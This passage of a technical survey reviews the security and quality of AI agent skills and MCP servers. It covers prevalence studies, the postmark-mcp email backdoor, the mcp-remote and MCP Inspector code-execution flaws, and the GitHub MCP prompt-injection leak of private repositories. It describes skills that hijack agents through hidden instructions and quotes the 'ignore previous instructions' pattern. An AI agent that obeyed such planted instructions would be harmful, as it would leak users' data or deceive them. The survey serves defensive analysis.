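It's hard to say how much higher the true share is. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious, and judged 1.9% to be attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 attacks, which would raise the share to 0.24%. But the researchers also reported that 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, which the paper's appendix calls "dormant malware". If that label is right, about 3,850 more skills are malicious and the share is 4.1%.

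The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The 605 skills that failed manual review are among the 4,130, and Liu and colleagues say most of them were benign. Code that runs only under certain conditions is also common in legitimate software. The 0.16% is best read as the share of skills in which the researchers observed malicious behavior, and the true share could be several times higher.

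False positives among the 157 are a smaller concern. The paper reports that 99.6% of the skills its method labels malicious are malicious, although the malicious skills in that test came from the same confirmed set. Stronger evidence is that registry maintainers reviewed all 157 reports and removed every skill.

### Data thieves, agent hijackers and one prolific actor

Liu and colleagues found two main types of attack. The first type, which they call data thieves, includes 110 skills (70.1%) that download and run a remote script but don't try to override the agent's instructions. These skills usually also collect credentials and send data out, much like a malicious software package.

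The second type, agent hijackers, consists of 16 skills (10.2%) that try to override the agent's instructions without running a remote script. One email skill instructed the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of messages without asking or telling the user. A skill that connected to the messaging service Slack banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Another, disguised as a safety aid that would make the agent more truthful, stated that its rules could not be bypassed.

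Eight skills did both, and the remaining 23 did neither. Some of these used the host's features against the user. A planning skill sent every request meant for Claude through the attacker's server, which exposed all the user's prompts and code. Another used the host's automatic hooks to monitor each of the agent's actions and send out the results.

A single actor produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, and together they covered 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. They also installed a script from the attacker's server.

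The study's averages therefore reflect this one operation as much as malicious skills in general. Without the operation, 72 confirmed malicious skills remain, or 0.07% of the collection.

The split into two types also looks less sharp. Liu and colleagues measured it with an odds ratio, which is 1 when two techniques appear together as often as chance predicts and lower when they appear together less often. The ratio for remote scripts and overridden instructions was 0.11. At least 83 of the actor's skills ran remote scripts, and if none of those overrode instructions, leaving them out raises the ratio to about 0.4. The distinction is still useful for defenders, because a program that scans for suspicious downloads won't detect a sentence about hidden email recipients.

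Both types mostly worked through text. Of the 632 harmful elements the researchers labelled, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts. The SKILL.md elements include commands written into the documentation, so not all of them were prompt injections.

One skill copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly but added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. The Skill-Inject benchmark tests almost the same attack, so that part of it is realistic.

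### Why other studies report much higher rates

Other counts, some of them newer, run from well under 1% to more than a third of all skills. *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026), from the antivirus company ESET, covers skills scanned between March and May. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives figures from October.

| Source and date | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
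|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi Security in The Hacker News, February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
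| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by people | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, May 2026 | Almost 900,000 | Blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 | Malicious, among skills submitted for scanning | 6,637 | 18.5% |

The 26.1% comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the earlier survey by Liu and colleagues. They use "vulnerability" for three things that their detector can't reliably tell apart: malice, such as code written to steal passwords; negligence, such as installing a library without specifying its version; and risky patterns that may be innocent, such as access to more files than the task needs. A skill with more than one of these still counts once.

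The survey found its most serious category of patterns, described as strongly suggesting malicious intent, in 5.2% of skills. A month later, the study of 98,380 skills drew on the same two catalogues and confirmed malice in 0.16%, about a thirtieth of that share. Part of the gap must come from attacks that the second study missed. But the candidates it did not confirm as malicious also included many honest security tools, so a suspicious pattern is weak evidence of the author's intent.

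Snyk's ToxicSkills study found 1,467 skills with a flaw of any severity, including skills with passwords left in the text by accident and skills that only read web pages. Snyk's detector found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The study's headline is misleading because it gives the prompt injection rate as 36% of skills and describes the 1,467 as malicious payloads.

People at Snyk reviewed hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious. They didn't review the rest by hand, so 76 is also a minimum. This may explain why it is so far below Koi's count of 341 from the same week.

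Snyk also says that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk's three critical detectors found nothing in the top 100 skills on skills.sh, another registry. That result makes popular skills look somewhat safer than they are, because Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on them. Still, a mass upload by one account raises the share of bad listings far more than the risk to someone who installs a well-known skill.

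### What the newer figures add

ESET blocked more malicious skills in May 2026 than in March, but they made up a smaller share of the skills it scanned. The number blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number of suspicious skills rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) presents this as a significant rise. Over the same period, however, the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3% and the suspicious share from about 17% to 3%.

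ESET may have started with riskier collections, so the fall doesn't prove that skills became safer. The rise in the totals also doesn't show that they became more dangerous.

ESET also defines "malicious" more broadly than the January study. Its malicious group includes skills for attacking company networks with tools such as Mimikatz, which defenders use in authorised tests and criminals use in break-ins. Another blocked skill evaluated videos and read the user's API key for Google's Gemini from a settings file. ESET was concerned that the author could later change the instructions to steal the key. Liu and colleagues would not have confirmed that skill as malicious on those grounds, because they required evidence of intentional abuse.

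VirusTotal's 18.5% covers only skills that reached it for scanning, and people have more reason to submit files they already distrust, so it doesn't estimate how common malicious skills are overall. The analysis is more useful as evidence of how malicious skills work. Of the 6,637 it identified, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language.

Snyk, by contrast, found malicious code in all of its confirmed cases and prompt injection in 91%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Snyk counts a command in the documentation as malicious code, and many skills in its sample belonged to campaigns that told users to download malware.

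Most of VirusTotal's malicious skills made no effort to hide their text. Only 90 (1.4%) did:

- 56 put the instruction after a long run of blank lines, up to 825 of them
- 28 put it in an HTML comment, which a web page doesn't display but the agent still reads
- 6 used invisible characters.

One of these skills retrieved statistics from the World Health Organization. After 733 blank lines, it had a hidden instruction for the agent to report a malaria incidence of zero for Nigeria, whatever the real figure was. The user gets a wrong number, but nothing is stolen. A few of the other hidden instructions were demonstrations that could do little harm, such as one that opened the computer's calculator, so a count of malicious skills includes some that never threatened anyone.

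### Victims, and two cases that are easy to misread

None of these studies shows how many people lost data, and installation counts give only a rough idea. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes credential-stealing skills on skills.sh that became malicious only after people had started using them. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs, which is not the number of users.

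The literature often cites two cases as proof that attackers already use skills for ransomware and espionage. In the first, researchers at the security company Cato Networks built a skill called "GIF Creator" that downloaded the MedusaLocker ransomware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* lists it as a real-world incident, but Liu and colleagues describe it as a demonstration in their earlier survey.

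The second case is GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Liu and colleagues write in the later paper that the campaign used a harmless-looking skill to install a backdoor. But the earlier survey and their own reference note on Anthropic's report both mention malicious MCP servers instead. According to the survey, the attackers used Claude Code with those servers to explore networks and harvest credentials. GTG-1002 therefore shouldn't count as a malicious skill case. The attackers appear to have equipped their own agent, which is a different danger from a user installing a stranger's extension.

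## Security failures in early Model Context Protocol servers and clients

Most of the best-known security failures in MCP's first year began in legitimate software, some of it from large companies. There was also a case of deliberately malicious software, like the skills in the last section.

The table lists six cases from 2025. Only one, the postmark-mcp package, was a deliberate attack on real users. The Asana case was an accident. Security researchers demonstrated the other four and reported no victims.

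| Case | What the attacker controlled | What the user had approved | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote, which links hosts to remote servers | A remote server's reply | Connecting to that server | None reported |
| MCP Inspector, a testing tool | A web page | Running the tool | None reported |
| postmark-mcp, an email server | The package's code | Letting the agent send email | Copied emails, number unknown |
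| GitHub's official server | One public bug report | Connecting their GitHub account | None (test account) |
| Asana's official server | Nothing, as there was no attacker | Connecting their Asana account | Possible exposure of data to other customers |
| Smithery, a hosting platform | One server submitted for hosting | Giving a key to someone else's honest server | None found |

### Code flaws in a client and a testing tool

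When remote MCP servers first appeared, most hosts could only talk to servers on the same computer. The program mcp-remote filled this gap. A host launches it like a local server, and it passes the messages on to a remote one. A remote server normally can't run anything on the user's machine, but a flaw in mcp-remote removed that protection. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how:

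1. The user adds a remote server's address to the host's settings, and mcp-remote contacts the server.
2. The server replies that the user must log in and supplies the address of a login page.
3. mcp-remote hands this address to a software library that opens it in the browser. On Windows, the library does so by building a command for PowerShell, Microsoft's command language.
4. A hostile server sends an address with a command hidden inside it, and PowerShell runs the command.

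At first the researchers could only start programs already on the computer, such as the calculator, without passing them any options. Options need spaces, and mcp-remote converted the spaces in a web address into other characters. It left the spaces unchanged if the address began with a made-up prefix instead of "http", which let the researchers run any command, although on macOS and Linux they had limited control over the options.

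The attack happens during the connection's setup, before the user asks the agent for anything, so the language model is not involved. An unencrypted connection to a legitimate server could also be exploited, because someone on the same local network could replace the server's reply. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

JFrog calls this the first full takeover of a client's computer in a "real-world scenario", meaning that the software was real, not that anyone attacked users. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed exploitation as "none" on the day of disclosure, which doesn't rule out later attacks. But Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes a supply chain attack that compromised 437,000 environments. The article also says that nearly half a million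 developers used mcp-remote, so the 437,000 figure seems to measure the program's popularity, not the number of break-ins.

The second flaw was in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing servers. Developers control it from a browser page, and a go-between program called a proxy starts the server under test. The proxy does this by running a command, and before version 0.14.1 it ran any command it received without checking who sent it.

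Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that a public website could send such a command. Browsers are supposed to keep websites away from programs on the visitor's computer, but some let through requests to 0.0.0.0, an address that leads to that computer. If a developer opened the attacker's page while the Inspector was running, the attacker could take control of the machine. Some developers may not have known it was running, since the `mcp dev` command in Anthropic's quickstart guide starts it automatically. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, also found copies of the Inspector that anyone could reach over the internet.

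Anthropic's fix gave each session a secret token and made the proxy reject requests from unknown websites. Lumelsky praises the company for acting promptly, but also says that Anthropic had known of the problem since another researcher reported it on March 26. The public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), is dated June 13, eleven weeks after that report.

Hosts had less dramatic flaws. Li and Gao found that none of the four hosts they examined checked whether the tool the model had chosen still existed. If a user removes a server and then continues an old conversation, the model may find the removed tool in the history and select it. The call fails, and the error message may lead the model to pick an unsuitable tool instead.

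The researchers also reported to Cursor that it ran the wrong tool when two servers used the same tool name. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classed it as a functional issue. That label understates the problem, because in the researchers' test the model selected one email server and Cursor sent the message through the other.

### A package that began copying email

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. In September 2025 Koi, the company behind the first ClawHavoc count, reported that the package was secretly copying every message to its developer. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

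Roughly the first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line of code that put an outside address in the hidden BCC field of each email. Because the package added the address after the model made its call, the call's arguments looked normal to any user who checked them, and the model received a report of success.

Koi partly presents the developer as an honest man who turned on his users. He published under his real name and had other legitimate projects. But Koi also says that he took the code from Postmark's GitHub repository and released it on npm under the same name. Postmark calls him an impersonator who built trust before adding the backdoor, and says it had never published its server on npm. His motive is unknown, but the distinction matters for prevention. Reading the code of an early version would have revealed no backdoor, while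 checking Postmark's official resources for the package would have shown that it wasn't Postmark's.

The number of victims is also unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated each of those as an organisation and assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi calls this a guess, and it is unreliable because one organisation can download a package many times. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm, barely more than Koi's figure for a single week. That total would also include downloads of the earlier, harmless versions.

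User approval failed as a safeguard when the version changed. A user who approved version 1.0.15 had not approved the new line, but many setups install new versions without the user's approval. Li and Gao note that the common launch command `npx` fetches a server's newest release each time it runs if the user's settings specify the "latest" version.

After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Deleting it prevented new installations, but existing copies kept running. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

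### A public bug report that exposed private files

An agent can also leak data through a server that has no malicious code or misleading tool descriptions. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and propose changes to the user's repositories, which are folders of project files. The agent can also read issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone on GitHub can post on a public repository.

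In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up a test account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They posted an issue on the game, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public game. Anyone could then read the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

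The issue's opening, quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, contained praise for the project and regret that its author wasn't better known. The proposed fix was to go through the README files (project introductions) in all the author's repositories and add a new chapter. A well-meaning contributor could have written much the same thing, so a filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would miss the attack.

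Willison attributes the leak to combining the abilities to read private data, read text from strangers and send data out. GitHub's server provides all three. GitHub keeps strangers out of private repositories, but the agent had the user's access to both private and public ones, so it could move data between them.

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so the user would have had several chances to stop the agent. Invariant Labs says many people choose "Always Allow", but gives no figures. It also doesn't report how often the attack worked, so the demonstration shows only that the leak was possible with one of the strongest models of the time.

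Invariant Labs concludes that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. It recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposes a rule, which its own product can enforce, that stops an agent from using more than one repository per session. This rule would have prevented the leak but would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories.

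The claim that GitHub can't fix this from its side is a little too strong. The proposed rule checks only calls to GitHub's tools, which all pass through GitHub's server, so the server could apply the same rule. The server still couldn't stop an agent from reading a private repository and sending the contents through a different server, such as one for email.

### Asana data that may have reached other customers

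Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025. On June 4, it discovered a bug that could show one customer's data to another. According to UpGuard (2025), the bug seems to have been there since the launch, so data may have been exposed for almost five weeks.

Asana kept many customers' data behind the same server, which didn't reliably check which customer each item belonged to. Even with no attacker involved, a user who asked an agent about their own projects might have received data about another company's, though only the kinds of data that the user's permissions covered. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes this to incomplete access controls.

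TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the platform had been leaking data for a month. Asana said only that the bug could have exposed data, and UpGuard found no sign that other users had viewed any. However, Asana also told customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests it thought some had received others' data.

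Customers might not have noticed another company's data if an agent had mixed it into a summary. On an ordinary web page, the unfamiliar project name would probably have stood out. SANS therefore advises customers to review AI-generated summaries and answers as well as access logs.

Asana immediately took the server offline and fixed the code, but it didn't notify affected customers until June 16. In the meantime, its public status notice described the outage as "maintenance" (reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, 2025). The server came back on June 17, and customers had to reconnect it manually so that each could decide whether to use it again.

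A customer could hardly have caught this bug in advance. Checking the publisher would have found nothing wrong because the server came from Asana itself, and there was no package to inspect because the code ran on Asana's machines.

### A hosting platform that exposed its servers

Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also runs them for developers. In June 2025 GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, discovered that a single server submitted to Smithery could give an attacker control of thousands of others.

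To submit a server, a developer gives Smithery a GitHub repository with a settings file that names the folder Smithery should package and run. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository, so the researchers entered "..", which means the folder one level up. This was the home folder of the account that built the servers. Their submission copied its contents and sent them to an address they controlled.

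The files included a key for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used. Smithery needed the key only to store packaged servers, but the key also gave control over the machines that ran them. It covered 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers and the rest parts of Smithery's own systems. The researchers ran a harmless command on one machine and found they had full administrator rights.

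They then recorded the network traffic of one hosted server and saw a client's request containing a key for the Brave search service. An attacker could have collected such keys from servers across the platform. The people at risk had connected to legitimate servers that worked correctly, and the weakness was in a build system that these users never saw.

Smithery did not keep a developer's submission away from its own files, and the key was not limited to storage. If it had been, the first failure would have been much less serious, though access to stored server packages could still have been dangerous.

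GitGuardian reported the problem on June 13. Smithery replaced the key the next day and finished the repair on June 15. GitGuardian wrote in its summary that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers", but the servers were only known to have been exposed, and GitGuardian reported no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had exploited the flaw.

A real attack could have kept causing damage after the repair. GitGuardian says that most MCP servers log in to other services with fixed keys that stay valid for a long time. MCP's documentation recommends OAuth, a login standard that can issue narrower permissions. GitGuardian adds that OAuth isn't a full remedy, since attackers had recently stolen OAuth credentials from the sales-software company Salesloft and used them to reach its customers' data.

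### How common the flaws are

Li and Gao measured the problem more widely by collecting 67,057 listings from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, host files. The other four, which account for 52,539 of the listings, only link to files elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub.

The researchers scanned servers from these four with MCPInspect, which searches code for places where text supplied by the model could reach a dangerous operation. In one chart-drawing server, for example, a tool passed the chart's description to a function that runs text as code. Anyone who could influence that description, perhaps through prompt injection, could run their own code on the user's machine.

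MCPInspect also searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording. The last column of the table counts listings that a stranger could take over by registering an abandoned GitHub account name.

| Registry | Servers analysed | Vulnerable code | Share | Suspicious descriptions | Listings open to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 8,484 | 377 | 4.4% | 6 | 209 |
| MCP Market | 6,262 | 148 | 2.4% | 2 | 145 |
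| MCP Store | 12,541 | 151 | 1.2% | 9 | 160 |
| Pulse MCP | 3,771 | 157 | 4.2% | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 31,058 | 833 | 2.7% | 18 | 516 |

MCPInspect didn't analyse all 67,057 servers, so the 833 vulnerable servers should not be divided by that total. The 2.7% is also rough, because Li and Gao describe the numbers in the second column as extracted tools but use them to calculate shares of servers. If those numbers do count tools, the share of vulnerable servers is higher, since one server often has several tools. Some servers also appear more than once because different listings point to the same repository.

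To test the scanner, the researchers inspected 41 of the 377 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and found that 37 had a real flaw, a precision of 90%. With a sample this small, the true precision could be from about 77% to 96%. The researchers didn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed. The scanner handles only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it can't find tools that a program adds from a list while running.

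*Agent Skills in the Wild* found a "vulnerability" in 26.1% of skills, about ten times the MCPInspect figure, but it also counted risky patterns that may be innocent. MCPInspect looked for a narrower set of coding mistakes, so the two figures don't show that MCP servers are safer than skills.

Li and Gao found that MCP Store had the highest share of empty repositories (4.25%) and of servers without a README file (10.11%). Basic vetting would catch both problems, which casts doubt on their suggestion that the store's low share of vulnerable servers reflects better vetting.

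Suspicious descriptions were much rarer than vulnerable code. Most of the 18 came from demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five others contained instructions to call another tool by name. For instance, one email tool's description included an instruction to mark messages as handled after listing them. This looks like careless design, but the agent could call the wrong tool if two servers had tools with the same name.

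The search also covered only variations on "ignore previous instruction" and attention-grabbing labels such as "important", which the researchers had used in their own test attacks. It would have missed a malicious instruction without such wording, so 18 is a poor guide to how common tool poisoning is.

The 516 listings open to takeover are about 1% of the 52,539. In 212 cases, the link was dead and the owner's GitHub account no longer existed. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, so a stranger could register it, recreate the repository and take over the listing. In the other 304, the owner had renamed the account and GitHub was redirecting visitors to the new address. The redirect ends if someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository there. Li and Gao checked that the names were free but didn't register them, and they report no actual takeovers.

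They found two more openings for an attacker:

- Of 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so, nine contained a developer's GitHub access token, and five of the tokens still worked. Anyone who copied one could have altered that developer's servers. Some developers had misread a template and pasted in their own token.
- On npm, 408 groups of packages had the same base name with different additions, such as "-mcp" and "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages belonged to different developers. Most may be honest coincidences, but a user can't tell from the name which one is official.

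These figures describe registries in the summer of 2025, before the malicious postmark-mcp release. MCPInspect would probably not have flagged that release anyway, because it searches for unsafe input handling and suspicious descriptions, not for a line of code that adds a hidden recipient to an email.

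## Testing whether a skill does its job without side effects

An extension that is neither malicious nor insecure can still make an agent worse at its work. It may load for the wrong task, give outdated advice or interfere with another extension. Some of these defects are visible in the files, but finding out whether they matter requires running the agent on the same tasks with and without the extension.

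### Defects of quality and how they show

| Defect | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Vague description | Leaves the skill unused when the task calls for it, and improvises |
| Over-broad description | Loads the skill for unrelated tasks and may follow a procedure that doesn't fit |
| Stale or wrong instructions | Tries commands that no longer exist, retries, or confidently delivers a wrong result |
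| Overlapping skills | Picks a different skill from one run to the next, or mixes two procedures |
| Embedded secret | Works through the author's account, may print the key in logs, and fails once the author cancels it |
| Unpinned dependency | Gets different results on different days, although nobody has edited the skill |

Many skills have weak descriptions. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) applied automatic checks to 138,133 SKILL.md files and found that 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use the skill. The paper also reports that 91.8% of the skills had at least one defect, but this count includes minor ones. The second most common defect was a heading that repeats the skill's name. The checks don't show whether any defect made an agent perform worse.

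In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Each model graded every description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether it had a clear purpose and stated the tool's limitations. The models' average grade was below 3 on at least one quality for 97.1% of the descriptions, and below 3 on clarity of purpose for 56%. Descriptions from official servers did not score significantly better than those from community servers.

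One of their examples is a stock-price tool. Its description mentions a start and an end date but doesn't name those parameters or give the date format. When a user asks about one month, the model uses a preset period instead and may fetch several years of prices. The answer can still be right, so a test that scores only answers would miss the waste.

Secrets such as keys and passwords are rarer, and Snyk's scan of ClawHub found them in 34 skills (described more fully in Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). Developers had left some in by accident, and attackers had included others deliberately. The scan also found that 2.9% of skills depended on outside addresses whose content could change what the agent does.

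### A test procedure

The skill that extracts tables from PDF files, introduced earlier, can serve as an example.

1. **Fix the tasks first.** Collect PDFs whose tables someone has already extracted by hand, and write a script that compares the agent's output with them. The requests shouldn't name the skill, and the skill mustn't contain the answers.
2. **Run every task with and without the skill.** Keep the model, host, tools and time limits the same. Start each run in a new session and an empty folder with memory switched off, or a later run may reuse what an earlier one learned.
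3. **Score success, cost and unwanted actions separately.** Cost includes tokens, time and the number of steps. For unwanted actions, log the files, commands and network addresses the agent uses. This skill should read one PDF, write one table and contact nobody.
4. **Add tasks on which the skill should stay unused.** Near misses are the most useful, such as summarising a PDF or copying a table from a web page.
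5. **Repeat the runs with the user's other skills installed.**

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison with three conditions: no skill, a skill chosen by a person, and a whole library the agent must choose from. If the skill helps in the second condition but not in the third, the agent probably has trouble finding it, and the developer should check its description first. If the skill doesn't help in either, the developer can tell the agent to load it. If it still doesn't help, the problem is probably in the instructions.

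MCP servers are supposed to mark a failed call with an error flag, but a test that counts only flagged errors could make a server look far more reliable than it is. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a survey of 1,470 servers in which a program called as many of their tools as it could. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) of the 5,983 results without the flag reported an error. The survey also found one tool that returned 557,766 tokens on average, more than many models can hold, although the median was 98.

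### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without a skill and 70% with it. A common standard for testing this difference is 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

The random variation in a single run is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. That is 0.24 at 60% and 0.21 at 70%, or 0.45 together. To meet the standard, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. The number of runs in each arm is then:

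*n* = 2.80² × 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 350

The whole test therefore takes about 700 independent runs, which is more than most users will pay for.

Pairing can reduce this. Much of the variation comes from the tasks, since some PDFs are easy and others nearly impossible. If the agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without, only the tasks with different outcomes tell the two arms apart. Let *d* be the share of such tasks. For the same 10-point difference, the number of pairs is:

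*n* = 2.80² × (*d* − 0.10²) / 0.10²

| Share of tasks with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 46% (the two outcomes are unrelated) | About 350 |
| 30% | About 230 |
| 20% | About 150 |

If outcomes with and without the skill differ on 20% of tasks, the test takes about 300 runs instead of 700. Data from Hasan and colleagues suggest that a rate this low is realistic. They ran 192 tasks with two versions of the same tool descriptions. Both versions succeeded on 46 tasks and both failed on 120, so the outcomes differed on 26 (13.5%). If the outcomes had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 82. Outcomes may differ more often between a skill and no skill than between two versions of one text.

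Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so running 35 tasks ten times each provides less information than 350 independent runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 350 runs provide about as much information as 350 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 64 independent ones. Adding tasks therefore usually provides more information than repeating them. Because of this correlation, Dong and colleagues plan to calculate their uncertainty by task. Their first version has no results yet and only four tasks, which are too few to represent scientific work even with three repeats of each.

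A small test can still detect a large effect. If six tasks succeed only with the skill and none succeed only without it, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time.

### What SkillsBench found

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such comparison. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task comes with skills that people selected and a script that checks the result. The researchers ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, in 18 combinations of model and host. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

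The host made a difference even when the model was the same:

| Model | Host | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
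| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |

In all three cases, the skills helped more in the model developer's own host than in OpenHands, an independent open-source host. A skill's score therefore applies to one combination of model and host, and a user should repeat the test after changing either.

The average gain is probably higher than an ordinary skill would produce, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The study had no control group that received irrelevant text of the same length, so part of the gain may come from giving the model more text.

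Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, in all three combinations tested. Some agents never found the skills, and some followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. Developers therefore can't assume that a model-written skill will help.

The selected skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, which is only four more failures in 54 runs and could easily be chance. The logs are stronger evidence that skills can do harm. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default, or sent the agent to a program it couldn't debug. *SoK* reports that on an earlier version of the benchmark, 16 of 84 tasks got worse, one by 39.3 points, although the average gain was almost the same at 16.2 points.

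Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work best. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Skills with the most exhaustive documentation added just 0.7 points. But each group contains different tasks, and a hard task may need more skills and longer instructions. Showing that length itself reduces the gain would require testing a long and a short version of the same skill on the same tasks.

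### What better tool descriptions change

Hasan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the defective tool descriptions, then measured success on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks. The median gain across four models was 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps rose by 67%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject.

The evidence behind the two medians is uneven. For three of the models, the researchers compared their new runs with another team's published results, so other differences between the set-ups may have affected the comparison. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2% (from 36 tasks to 49), while its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. The increase in steps therefore comes entirely from the weaker comparisons with published results. Qwen3-Next also received shorter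 descriptions than the other models because its context was smaller, so the longer descriptions may have caused the extra steps.

Connecting a tool can also make answers worse. In *Help or Hurdle?* (2025), giving six models automatic access to MCP tools reduced their accuracy by 9.5% on average. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason to include test runs without the tool.

### How other installed skills interfere

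In SkillsBench, agents usually opened the skills they needed, but the only skills added for each task were the ones meant for it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* repeated the benchmark with agents that had to pick out the right skill from irrelevant ones or search for it, and found that success fell as conditions became more realistic.

*Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, of which one was right for the task. Most of the drop in performance came between 1 and 10 skills, and agents more often used no skill than picked a wrong one. The models that were best at using a skill when it applied weren't necessarily the best at not using it when it didn't, so a test should report missed and unwanted uses separately.

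Test results also depend on which other skills are present. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to decide when a skill was unnecessary, then added 50 unrelated skills to its usual 18. The model never called any of the 50, but its success rate fell from 24.2% to 21.4%. The added skills covered subjects such as fitness and music, which are easy to rule out. Similar skills are harder to rule out, and *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that they substantially reduced agents' ability to select the right one. It also found that selecting the right skill didn't guarantee success and that a related skill could still help, so testers should score the finished task as well as the choice of skill.

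*SkillCoach* (2026) adds real skills to a library step by step to find out how large it can get before skill selection gets worse. Selection is scored from 0 to 1, and the score combines missed and mistaken choices. The limit is the library size at which the score has fallen by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover. A company could use the same method to decide how many skills to install for each team.

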